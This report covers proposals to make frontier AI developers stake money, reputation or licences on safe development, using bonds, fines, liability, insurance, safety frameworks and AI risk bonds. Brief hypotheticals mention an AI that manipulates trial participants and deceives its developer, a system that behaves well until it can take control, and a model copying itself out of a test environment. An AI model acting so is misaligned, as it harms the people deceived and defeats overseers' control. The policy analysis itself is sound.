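# Staking reputation, money or regulatory standing on safe AI development

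## What does it mean to stake something on safe AI development?

A stake is something of value that a person or organisation will lose if a stated failure occurs or if they break a stated promise. Several proposals would have the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, stake something on the safety of those models. Depending on the proposal, the stake would be money, a company's reputation, a researcher's grant or a licence to operate.

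Staking something on a promise is a much older idea than AI. Suppose a builder agrees to finish a house by the end of June, but the customer worries that the builder will leave it unfinished if a better-paid job comes along in April. The builder therefore deposits $20,000 with a solicitor. The builder gets the money back if the house is finished on time; otherwise, the customer gets it and can hire someone else. The builder can still leave in April, but knows from the day of signing that doing so would cost $20,000. Money that someone deposits or guarantees in advance on terms like these is called a bond.

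Any such arrangement has six parts, and its designer has to settle all of them:

- who posts the stake
- what it consists of
- who holds it
- what triggers its loss (the event or finding is the trigger, and the loss is the forfeiture)
- who judges whether the trigger has occurred
- where the forfeited value goes

California's scheme for driverless cars is a real example that falls somewhere between construction and AI development. A manufacturer that wants to test these cars on the state's public roads must first show that it could pay for accidents. Under the California DMV's section of the *California Code of Regulations*, it can do so by giving the Department of Motor Vehicles a $5 million bond from a surety, a third party that guarantees the bond for a fee and tries to recover any payout from the bonded firm. Under wording from the California DMV (2020), a manufacturer could instead use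 an insurance policy or a certificate of self-insurance, but could not substitute a plain deposit for the bond. Inside Global Tech reports that the state's 2026 rules keep the choice between insurance, self-insurance and a surety bond. The choice matters because self-insurance comes close to self-bonding, where a firm guarantees its obligations by its own financial strength and sets no money aside.

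| Part | Builder | Driverless-car tester with a surety bond | AI developer (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who posts it | The builder | The manufacturer, through a surety | The company training the model |
| What it is | $20,000 in cash | A $5 million guarantee | $500 million in cash |
| Who holds it | A solicitor | The department has the bond, the surety has the money | A regulator or a trustee |
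| Trigger | No finished house on 30 June | A court judgment for injury, death or property damage | Release of a model without the promised safeguards |
| Who judges | The solicitor, by looking | A court | An auditor, a regulator or a court |
| Where the value goes | The customer | The people harmed | Victims if there are any, otherwise perhaps safety research |

The last column is made up, and the problems are in its lower half. Outsiders can't see whether an AI company tested its model properly the way they can see that a house has no roof. A designer can avoid this problem by making harm the trigger, as California does for cars, because injuries and court judgments are hard to miss. But if the harm is a catastrophe, the stake isn't forfeited until after the event it was meant to prevent. Making a broken promise the trigger brings the loss forward, perhaps by years, but somebody has to get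 inside the company to learn of the breach, and somebody has to rule that it was one. There may also be no victim to pay, so the designer has to pick another recipient, and a regulator that keeps forfeited money has a financial reason to find breaches.

### What a developer could put at risk

Money is the easiest stake to describe because someone can count it, lock it up and hand it over. The other stakes in this report fit the six parts less neatly.

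A company's reputation is the willingness of customers, investors, staff and business partners to deal with it, so the company can't deposit it as it would money. Each of these people judges separately whether the company has failed. The reputational penalty is the value the company loses because they trust it less, beyond any fines and damages. No one can fix the size of this penalty in advance. It also compensates no one, because customers who leave take their money to a rival, not to the people the company harmed.

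Individuals, university groups and non-profits that depend on grants can stake their research funding. The funder can withhold later payments or demand a clawback, the return of money it has already awarded. The funder therefore both holds the stake and decides whether it is forfeited.

Regulatory standing covers licences, certificates, delegated powers and legal protections that an authority grants and can take away. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, under government authority and oversight, certify developers that choose to take part, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A certified company would have something to lose even though it had deposited nothing. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would similarly shield a developer from liability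 for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report. Lawyers call protection on stated conditions a safe harbour. How much a company fears losing this protection depends on how likely it thinks the lawsuits are.

### Fines, liability and insurance

Stakes are easy to confuse with other ways of penalizing a company. The differences are clearest just before and just after a failure.

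A developer stakes something on safe AI development when it hands over or exposes a particular thing of value in advance and loses it if the development proves unsafe. Fines and liability for damages don't require a developer to set anything aside in advance. A public authority must establish and collect a fine afterwards, and the people harmed can collect what a court awards them only if the developer still has the money. An insured developer pays a premium in advance, but the insurer bears the loss up to the limit of the policy.

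American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, rely on fines. Illinois will fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same structure as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The heavier duties in the Illinois law fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue for a year. A bond could be just as small, but the company would deposit the money before any violation and would usually have to satisfy the holder to get it back, whereas the state must pursue a fine afterwards.

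Liability can be far larger than a fine and still take no money from a developer until harm has occurred. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the advocacy group's model bill, which would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, whether or not victims can prove a defect. The new liability would apply only once the harm reaches 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers the delay partly a strength, because people make the key decisions when they know more about the facts, whereas rules that apply in advance make companies pay up front for risks that others may dispute. A bond combines the two approaches, since the company commits money in advance but whether it loses that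 money is decided later.

Insurance is meant to move a loss onto somebody else, which is the opposite of a stake, but it can still reward care. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to risk-based premiums, the standards insurers set before they will cover a client, and policy exclusions. They give the example of commercial property owners who put on new roofs and accepted higher deductibles to get better rates. The deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder still has to pay, is a small stake inside an insurance contract. A surety resembles an insurer, but it seeks repayment from the firm, so the loss is supposed to end up with the firm that failed.

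### Why people propose stakes for AI

The usual argument starts with harm to third parties. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the example of OpenAI selling a product whose use may harm someone who had no part in the sale. Economists call such a harm an externality. The product's price does not include it, so neither buyer nor seller has a financial reason to spend enough on preventing it. Making the developer pay for the harm would, in principle, give it that reason.

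That remedy works only if the developer can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that an AI system could help cause something worse than either. A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof, and the threat of liability does not fully deter it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that AI poses an "extreme" form of this problem, since after an existential catastrophe there may be hardly anyone left to hold accountable.

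No deposit would cover the pandemic figure of $16 trillion, which is more than three million times the size of California's driverless-car bond. So, at least for the worst outcomes, the case for stakes rests less on compensation than on the freedom to choose what triggers forfeiture. A developer could forfeit a stake for skipping a safety test, before anyone has died and while the company is still solvent, whereas damages are available only after harm occurs.

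The Future of Life Institute complains that victims would have to prove negligence or a defect when information about the relevant design and training choices is held inside a few laboratories. Governments have much the same difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. A stake doesn't reveal what happens inside a laboratory, but outsiders might still learn something from one, since a company that knows its precautions are poor should hesitate to bet a large sum on them. This only works if poor precautions would lead to forfeiture, because a company that expects nobody to find out has little reason not to post the bond.

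The remaining reason is competition. A company that moves money and computing power from building stronger models to making them safe may let a rival get ahead. Friedman describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company cuts corners because it can't trust the others to hold back, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. His example is Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots, then concluded that they would arrive with or without him. "Now it's pedal to the metal," Musk said. A stake can increase the penalty for cutting corners, but a company that posts one alone puts itself at a further disadvantage. Competition is therefore mostly a reason to require stakes from every leading developer.

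### Frontier safety frameworks

If the trigger is a broken promise, the most obvious promises to use are those in developers' frontier safety frameworks. These are developers' published rules for testing their most capable models and for what they will do if the models prove dangerous.

A typical framework centers on if-then rules. The company names an ability that would be dangerous and the level at which it becomes so, then tests its models for it. If a model reaches that level, the company must protect it better against theft and misuse before going further. If the company can't do that, it must hold back the release or stop development. One such level in Anthropic's policy, as it stood in late 2025, was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework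 had two levels, "High", which required safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also required them during development.

These examples come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. All twelve described safeguards for release and some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven stated an intention to test in ways that would not underestimate a model's abilities.

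Tying a bond to these frameworks would be difficult for two reasons. First, their wording can be imprecise. OpenAI's framework asked for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and competent judges could disagree about whether a given set does. Second, all twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, so a company may be able to change a promise it would otherwise break.

California has since made the voluntary practice mandatory for the largest developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must write, publish and comply with such a framework. It must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds,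 the use of outside assessors, the security of the model and the risks of using it inside the company. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. They may change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Illinois will add a yearly independent audit from 2028, which would give a future bond scheme the outside check it badly needs.

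### How close existing rules and proposals come

Many AI proposals that people discuss alongside bonds differ from them in at least one of the six parts. Friedman would have the rest of the industry pay when one company causes a catastrophe it can't afford, but nobody would post anything in advance. Trout would charge developers a fee that rises with their risk, in exchange for a government indemnity. The fees would go towards safety research, so a careful developer would pay less but get nothing back. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends AI catastrophe bonds, which would put investors' money at risk instead of the developer's. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes their absence from the market to the lack of an accepted trigger.

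A search up to December 2026, mostly of American sources, found no general legal scheme in force under which frontier AI developers post safety bonds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026, including six American state bills, the European Union's code of practice and the commitments from Seoul. It identifies safety frameworks, their publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation as common measures, but not deposits. The federal FRONTIER Act bill would go further than the states in some respects. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* lists its duties for large developers as a published framework, a yearly independent audit and registration, with continuous outside assessment for the very largest.

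## When does the threat of losing a stake make a developer safer?

There is no record of how frontier developers would behave with a bond at risk, but economists have a simple way to calculate how large the bond would need to be.

Imagine a developer about to release a model. Its managers could skip a safeguard, such as two more months of testing, and save an amount G. Skipping it raises the chance of a serious failure by d. If a failure happens, the developer forfeits its stake, B, with probability q, which is below 100 per cent because investigators may not trace the harm to the model or may not be able to prove what they suspect. Skipping the safeguard therefore adds d × q × B to the developer's expected losses (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). A developer that cares only about money will keep the safeguard if

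d × q × B ≥ G

Suppose skipping a safety measure saves a developer $200 million and raises the chance of failure by 2 percentage points, and half of all failures lead to forfeiture. Skipping then raises the chance of losing the stake by 1 percentage point, so the stake must be at least $20 billion to deter it. With a stake of $1 billion, the expected loss from skipping would be only $10 million, and the developer would gain $190 million on average.

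These calculations depend heavily on what triggers the loss of the stake. If the developer forfeits it for breaking its promise to test, whether or not anything goes wrong, then d drops out and all that matters is how often somebody finds and proves the breach.

| Trigger | Chance that skipping costs the developer its stake | Stake needed to outweigh a $200 million saving |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, 2 points likelier, proved half the time | 1% | $20 billion |
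| Harm, 2 points likelier, always proved | 2% | $10 billion |
| Harm, 0.1 points likelier, proved half the time | 0.05% | $400 billion |
| Broken promise, proved half the time | 50% | $400 million |
| Broken promise, proved one time in twenty | 5% | $4 billion |

The $400 billion row matters for more than rare accidents, because managers act on the d they believe in. If the true figure is 2 points but they sincerely think it is 0.1, a $20 billion stake on harm won't change their behaviour. A stake on the broken promise still would, because they need only believe that an auditor might catch them, even if they don't think the model is dangerous.

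Developers also have something to lose without a formal stake. If a failure would certainly cost the developer $5 billion in lost business, skipping already carries an expected loss of $100 million, and a $10 billion stake would add the rest of the expected loss needed to deter it.

### What the stake costs a careful developer

Even a developer that never skips safety work pays for having $20 billion at risk. If investing the money in its business would earn 5 percentage points more than the interest on the deposit, the bond costs it $1 billion a year. The developer could also lose the bond wrongly, because an auditor misreads the evidence or a court blames the company's model for somebody else's mistake. If the chance of losing the whole bond this way is 0.5 per cent a year, the expected cost is another $100 million a year.

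So if the developer faces one such decision a year, it pays $1.1 billion a year to show that it won't skip a test to save $200 million. That expense doesn't deter skipping, because the developer bears the cost of the locked-up capital whether or not it runs the test. The stake deters skipping only to the extent that skipping makes forfeiture more likely. A surety could reduce the cost of the capital, but some firm would have to be willing to guarantee $20 billion for a company whose risks it may not understand.

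A smaller stake with better inspection looks far more attractive on these numbers. Raising the chance of proving a broken promise from 5 to 50 per cent cuts the necessary stake from $4 billion to $400 million. At the same 5-point rate, that saves $180 million a year in capital costs, enough to pay for many auditors.

### Large stakes and few inspections

Economists first worked out much of this for employees. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered police officers, auditors and other officials who might take bribes. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* summarises their model. An official earns a wage w, could earn v in another job, and is offered a bribe b. The state catches a corrupt official with probability p and dismisses them. The official stays honest if the pay premium, w − v, is at least b × (1 − p)/p. For a $10,000 bribe, the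 premium has to be at least $40,000 if the chance of detection is 20 per cent, and at least $990,000 if it is 1 per cent.

The premium works as a stake because a dismissed official loses it, but it also means that the public overpays its officials. Becker and Stigler suggested charging an entry fee equal to the premium, in effect a bond, so that an honest official earns only the market wage overall. Since audits cost money and a bigger fee apparently costs nothing, the state could cut audits almost to zero and raise the fee to compensate. But Olken points out that a high entry fee would encourage the state to dismiss people without cause.

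In *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, Akerlof and Katz (1988) show that a worker won't shirk if the bond is at least the gain from shirking divided by the chance of getting caught. This is equivalent to the condition for AI developers, with d × q as the chance of getting caught. They also show that timing matters. Employers often pay senior staff more, so that workers gradually build up something to lose, but new recruits have built up nothing yet and so aren't deterred from shirking. A bond that an AI developer paid in yearly instalments would likewise deter least in the first years, so the developer should fund it in full before the first release it covers.

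If large bonds and rare inspections are so efficient, employers ought to use them everywhere. They don't. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, found that American firms spent heavily on watching their staff and almost never took bonds from them. About 7 per cent of private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, even on a narrow definition. Lack of cash can't be the whole explanation, since most workers could put down something. (Bonds do exist in places. Bryson, Forth and Zhou found them for chief executives at about a tenth of Chinese corporations, worth around 14 per cent of the executives' cash pay.)

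Dickens and colleagues think two other obstacles matter more. The first is that American and English courts had long refused to enforce contract terms that made someone pay far more than the loss they caused. A legislature could avoid this for AI by writing the bond into a statute. The second is harder to remove by law. People dislike imposing a punishment that seems out of proportion to the offence, and officials tend not to carry it out. A regulator might well hesitate to take $20 billion from a company over a skipped test that hurt nobody. If so, raising B lowers q, and the stake deters less than the multiplication suggests.

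They also reject sending forfeited bonds to charity as an easy fix for the danger that whoever holds a bond will seize it unfairly. The holder would gain nothing directly from a forfeiture, but could still threaten one to extract favours. They ask whether the reader would hand them $10,000 on those terms. An AI developer might ask the same question about posting a bond with a government that also wants special access to its models.

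### Getting from inspection to forfeiture

Olken ran an experiment in Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly visit, instead of the usual 4 per cent chance. Engineers dug samples out of the roads and compared what the villages had really spent with what they had reported. About 28 per cent of the reported spending on the main items was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, and 19 per cent in villages that knew auditors would come.

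That is a real improvement, but a lot of theft remained even when inspection was certain. One likely reason is that the auditors mostly found missing receipts and irregular tenders, which looked suspicious but didn't prove a crime. For an AI bond, q has to be the probability that the developer loses the money. A yearly audit could find that a company's test records were incomplete without giving a tribunal enough evidence to conclude that the company had broken a promise.

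Evidence from Buenos Aires supports the idea that the stake and the inspection have to work together. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, studied what public hospitals paid for basic supplies, where inflated prices suggested kickbacks. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months of the crackdown. During that period, hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers paid no less than others, presumably because close scrutiny was enough to keep everyone honest. When scrutiny eased to a moderate level, hospitals with better-paid officers did pay lower prices. Well-paid officers have more to lose, and this seems to have mattered when detection was possible but not close to certain. The study covers only one city's hospitals, and the stake was wages, so it supports the logic of the model but doesn't establish how large an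 AI bond should be.

### Developers that cannot pay

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer has the money it stands to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers parties that don't. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so will take no more care than if the harm were $30,000. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets can build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

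In the model, an injurer has assets y and might cause harm h. Spending x on precautions reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level of spending for society minimizes x + p(x) × h. When y is smaller than h, the injurer instead minimizes something closer to x + p(x) × y, and so takes too little care. Injurers with fewer assets take less care, and those with few enough take none.

A bond doesn't always deter a company more than a fine would. If a company has $100 billion and can and will pay whatever it owes, a $20 billion bond gives it the same expected loss as a $20 billion fine with the same trigger and the same chance of proof. The fine is also much cheaper, because nobody has to lock up any money. But a company with only $5 billion will treat the $20 billion fine as a $5 billion one. A bond could help in that case, though the company can't post $20 billion of its own.

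The company can post part of the $5 billion as a deposit. This keeps the money available for a later penalty, though it doesn't give the company more to lose. Years may pass between a skipped test and a court judgment, and in that time the company could pay its cash out to shareholders, pledge its assets to lenders or spend everything on computing power. It could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little. Shavell mentions making parent companies liable as one answer to this, and a deposit is another.

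If a surety guaranteed the full $20 billion, it would bear most of the loss, because it could recover at most $5 billion from the developer. The developer would have more reason to take care only if the surety could see how it behaved and charged it accordingly. Shavell reached the same result for compulsory insurance. Requiring people to buy full coverage leads them to take the right amount of care when insurers can observe their precautions, but when insurers can't, it may leave them less careful than if they had no insurance and stood to lose their own assets. His example is a utility whose insurer can't tell how well it trains its operators, which is similar to an AI company whose surety can't tell how well it tests its models.

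Regulators could instead exclude companies with few assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a rule that bars anyone with less than a set level of assets from a risky activity. The rule excludes the people with the weakest incentives to be careful, but some of them would have done more good than harm. He concludes that the best requirement is always below the full harm a participant could cause. In his basic model, the rule doesn't make those who meet it more careful, because they had the same assets at risk before. He notes that it can make companies more careful if it requires their owners to put in fresh capital.

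Shavell's 1986 paper also compared strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm it causes, with negligence, where it pays only if it took too little care. The comparison matters for designing a bond because injurers with few assets behave better under negligence. Taking care frees them from liability altogether under that rule, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

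The same applies to stakes. Suppose the chance of failure in the first example is 1 per cent with the safeguard and 3 per cent without it. If the developer loses its stake after any proved failure, skipping the safeguard raises the chance of failure by 2 points, and the stake has to be $20 billion. If it loses the stake only when it skipped the safeguard and a failure followed, skipping raises the chance of a punishable failure from zero to 3 per cent, and about $13.3 billion is enough. A developer that used the safeguard also keeps its stake if a failure happens anyway. But this rule requires proof of what the developer did as well as what its model did, and any doubt about that lowers q again.

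Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for treating injurers who can't pay and injurers who escape detection as one problem. A bond solves only the first problem, because it secures B but doesn't change q.

### Companies worth a trillion dollars

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth well over a trillion dollars, so it could afford to pay for most harms. Even $1 billion of property damage, the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, is only 0.1 per cent of a trillion dollars. A bond would add almost nothing to a court's power to collect such a sum. The present rules are weak because a fine like Illinois's $1 million for a first violation would not outweigh a $200 million saving, even if the state caught the company every time. Legislators who want to deter a company this rich from ordinary failures could do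 more by raising fines than by demanding deposits.

The case for a bond is stronger for harms on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused $125 billion in damage. A trillion-dollar company's market value is mostly what investors expect it to earn in future, and they would expect far less if its model had just caused a disaster. Its ability to pay could collapse in the same week the claims arrived. Government bonds posted as a bond in a trustee's account would keep their value, though.

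Even the largest company is judgment-proof when the harm exceeds what it is worth. Suppose a $200 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe, like the coronavirus pandemic, by 0.01 percentage points. The safeguard prevents $1.6 billion of expected harm, eight times its cost. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose only that trillion, so the safeguard reduces the company's expected losses by $100 million, and the company does better financially without it. Adding a bond for the same catastrophe doesn't help, because the company would be depositing money it already stood to lose.

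Weil likewise argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. Past that point, the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm got worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If he is right, the ordinary harms for which fines and bonds work well are the smaller part of the problem.

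### When nobody is left to collect

Human extinction is the hardest case. No court would order the forfeiture, so q is zero. B is also zero in a sense, because the shareholders would be dead and the money would be worth nothing to them. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof in this case too, so a public guarantee doesn't help.

The people who run AI companies arguably already have their lives at stake, which may make them more careful but hasn't made them stop. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and their companies have kept building more powerful models. Each leader may think that a rival would build the same thing anyway.

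Any penalty for risking a catastrophe has to come before the catastrophe happens. Both a bond that the developer forfeits for breaking a promise and Trout's risk-based fee would come early enough. Weil would wait for smaller harms that show how much worse things could have been, then make the developer pay for the risk as well as the damage.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the system has also shown that it will deceive people in ways that neither its developer nor the drug company wanted, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which are payments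 beyond the victims' losses, for the catastrophe the developer risked. LawAI describes suitable cases as those where the harm is small enough for the company to pay for without going bankrupt.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $160 million. If the model is a thousand times likelier to cause a smaller harm that reveals this risk, the chance of the smaller harm is 1 in 100. A $16 billion penalty for it would then make the developer's expected payment $160 million, and a large company could pay that penalty. If the smaller harm is only ten times likelier than the catastrophe, the penalty has to be $1.6 trillion, which, like the cost of the catastrophe itself,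 is more than the developer could pay.

Weil writes that with 1,000 warning incidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten they probably can't give developers enough reason to reduce the most extreme risks. Warning incidents have to be much more likely than catastrophes, so that a developer deciding today expects to pay damages for one, but they don't have to come first in any particular case.

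### Which catastrophes give warnings

Cyberattacks probably fit Weil's scheme best. Criminals who use a model to break into hospitals or banks will usually succeed on a small scale more often than on a large one, and the victims can count their losses. Open misbehaviour by AI agents also fits reasonably well, if it is frequent and clumsy enough to hurt someone who can sue.

The scheme looks less effective against engineered pandemics. Few people are likely to attempt one, and a pathogen that fails to spread may injure nobody, leaving no lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages. One that does spread may go from a few cases to millions. The scheme is weakest against an AI system that understands its situation and avoids giving any warning by behaving well until it can take control. Weil describes this possibility and accepts that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may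 need a backstop, such as requiring approval before release, as they do with drugs.

Some harms also have no obvious plaintiff. Weil gives the example of election interference and misinformation, over which nobody would be entitled to bring this kind of suit. Another of his examples is a company that publishes details of its work, which helps rivals catch up and may push the leading laboratories to hurry.

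Trout objects to punitive damages even where warnings do occur. Awarding them on this basis would be unprecedented and might violate the American constitutional right to due process. Judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and their estimates would vary wildly. A developer facing such unpredictable penalties may find lawyers a safer investment than safety research. This last objection seems especially strong, since a developer can respond to a penalty only if it can tell which precaution would have reduced it.

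A developer could also learn to prevent the small harm without reducing the large risk. For example, it might train its clinical-trial system never to pressure patients but leave the system's general tendency to deceive intact. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He would tie the punitive damages closely to how much the precautions against the small harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right thing to measure, but nobody yet knows how to measure it reliably.

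A bond could cover some of the cases that lawsuits miss, because the developer could forfeit it even when nobody was hurt. For example, the developer might lose part of the bond if a model tried to copy itself out of a test environment. But often only the developer's own staff would see this happen, and the bond would give them a reason to look less hard.

### After the stake has gone

Every calculation above assumes that the developer can still save its stake. Suppose it has put up $1 billion, released a model without a promised safeguard, and expects an auditor to find out next month. It will lose the money whatever it does. If its staff now discover that the model is helping people attack power grids, withdrawing it would cost revenue and save none of the bond, so the threat of losing the bond no longer gives the company a reason to be careful when care is most urgent.

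Dickens and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a thief who faces death for stealing $10 and so might as well take $10,000. They suggest taking a larger share of the bond for more serious offences. An AI developer might lose $200 million for missing a test, another $300 million for releasing the model anyway and the remaining $500 million for failing to withdraw it once the danger was clear. It would then still have money to save at each step. But this weakens deterrence at the start. With a 50 per cent chance of proof, the expected loss from missing the test is only $100 million, which would not outweigh a larger saving.

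A duty to replenish keeps the developer's money at risk after a forfeiture. The developer has to restore the bond to $1 billion, and may lose that too if it breaks another promise. If each new breach counts separately, the duty also helps while a first forfeiture is looming, because the developer knows it will soon have a second billion at risk. The developer gets the refill back if it keeps its promises, so the refill isn't a second fine.

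Between forfeiting its bond and replacing it, though, the developer has nothing on deposit. ALEC's *Bail Forfeiture Payments Act*, a model law for American states, addresses a similar gap. If a defendant misses court and the bail agent who guaranteed their appearance doesn't pay the resulting judgment, no court in the state may accept new bonds from that agent until the debt is settled. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on new training runs and releases until the developer had restored its bond.

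A rich company would refill the account within days, but one that had just lost most of its money might not be able to. The regulator would then have to enforce the ban, perhaps against a business with thousands of staff and millions of customers. Even if the regulator enforced it, the models the company had already released would still be in use, and no bond would cover them.

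## Which proposals would put money at risk for AI failures?

Under most of the financial schemes proposed for AI, bond investors, an insurer or the government would pay if a model caused harm, and the developer would lose only what it had paid for their protection. A deposit, by contrast, deters a developer because the developer itself would lose the money. The price of protection can still reward care, but only if whoever sets it can tell a careful developer from a careless one and adjusts it in time.

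### AI Risk Bonds

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) adapts the catastrophe bond to AI. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn high interest unless a defined disaster occurs, in which case they lose their principal. Insurers have used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s. In the AI version, a developer sells a bond and a third party holds the investors' principal in escrow. If the developer's system causes a harmful event defined in the bond's terms, some or all of the principal goes to the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest.

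The bonds are meant for failures of present-day systems, such as confident falsehoods, not for human extinction. In one small case that Papyshev and colleagues discuss, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 because its Gemini model had wrongly named a man as the owner of a betting site.

Their pricing model asks what return a developer would have to offer. Z is the impact of the AI system, with negative numbers for harm. Investors expect Z to average μ, and s measures how widely they think it could vary. If Z falls to a threshold τ or below, they lose everything. Papyshev and colleagues assume that beliefs about Z follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, so the chance of losing the principal is

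p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Investors could instead buy a riskless asset that returns r. They dislike risk, to a degree a. Competition pushes the bond's return, R, to the level at which both investments are equally attractive:

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

The expressions 1 − e^(−aR) and 1 − e^(−ar) measure how much investors value each payment, assuming each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. R and r include the principal, so an R of 1.074 means 7.4 per cent interest.

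Suppose the riskless asset pays 4 per cent, a is 1, μ is 0, s is 2.5 and τ is −10. The chance of loss is 1.8 per cent and the bond has to pay 7.4 per cent. Papyshev and colleagues prove two propositions about what would bring this figure down:

- R falls as μ rises. If investors come to expect an average impact of 2, the bond has to pay only 5.5 per cent.
- R falls as s shrinks, as long as μ is above τ. If the developer explains its system well enough to cut s from 2.5 to 2, the bond has to pay 5.2 per cent, even though investors expect the same average impact as before.

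Under the formula, the developer has a third way to save money, which takes no safety work. If it moves the threshold from −10 to −15, so that only a worse disaster triggers a payout, the bond has to pay just 4.5 per cent. Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer write its own trigger, and they expect investors to demand a higher return if it is too lenient, narrow or vague. Investors may well charge more for a vague trigger, but a narrow one protects their principal, so they should accept a lower return for it, as they do in the model. Future victims lose from a narrow trigger but have no part in the sale, so somebody other than the developer and the investors would have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

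### What investors would need to know

R depends on what investors believe about the system, whatever its true risk, so a developer can lower its costs by making the system safer or by making investors more confident. To keep that confidence in line with the facts, Papyshev and colleagues propose that accredited auditors rate each system's μ and s. Investors would use these ratings much as they use credit ratings. To keep the auditors independent, a neutral body could assign them in rotation, and they would not be allowed to sell consulting to the developers they rate or earn a fee for a good result.

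Even an honest auditor might not be able to estimate the chance of loss that the model requires. Papyshev and colleagues accept that auditors can't predict unpredictable behaviour and can only certify that a developer manages its risks as well as anyone knows how to. Investors can't tell from such a certificate whether the chance of loss is 1.8 per cent or 5 per cent, a difference that would raise the return from 7.4 to 14.1 per cent in the example above.

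Papyshev and colleagues also describe a lower R as cheaper financing, and count the forfeiture of principal among the reasons a developer would take care. But the developer can't buy chips with money held in escrow, so it is buying insurance. The principal belongs to the investors. If a $100 million bond pays out, they lose $100 million and the developer loses nothing beyond the interest. If the developer had put $100 million of its own into the same account, the victims would have the same guarantee of payment and the developer would have $100 million to lose.

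### AI catastrophe bonds

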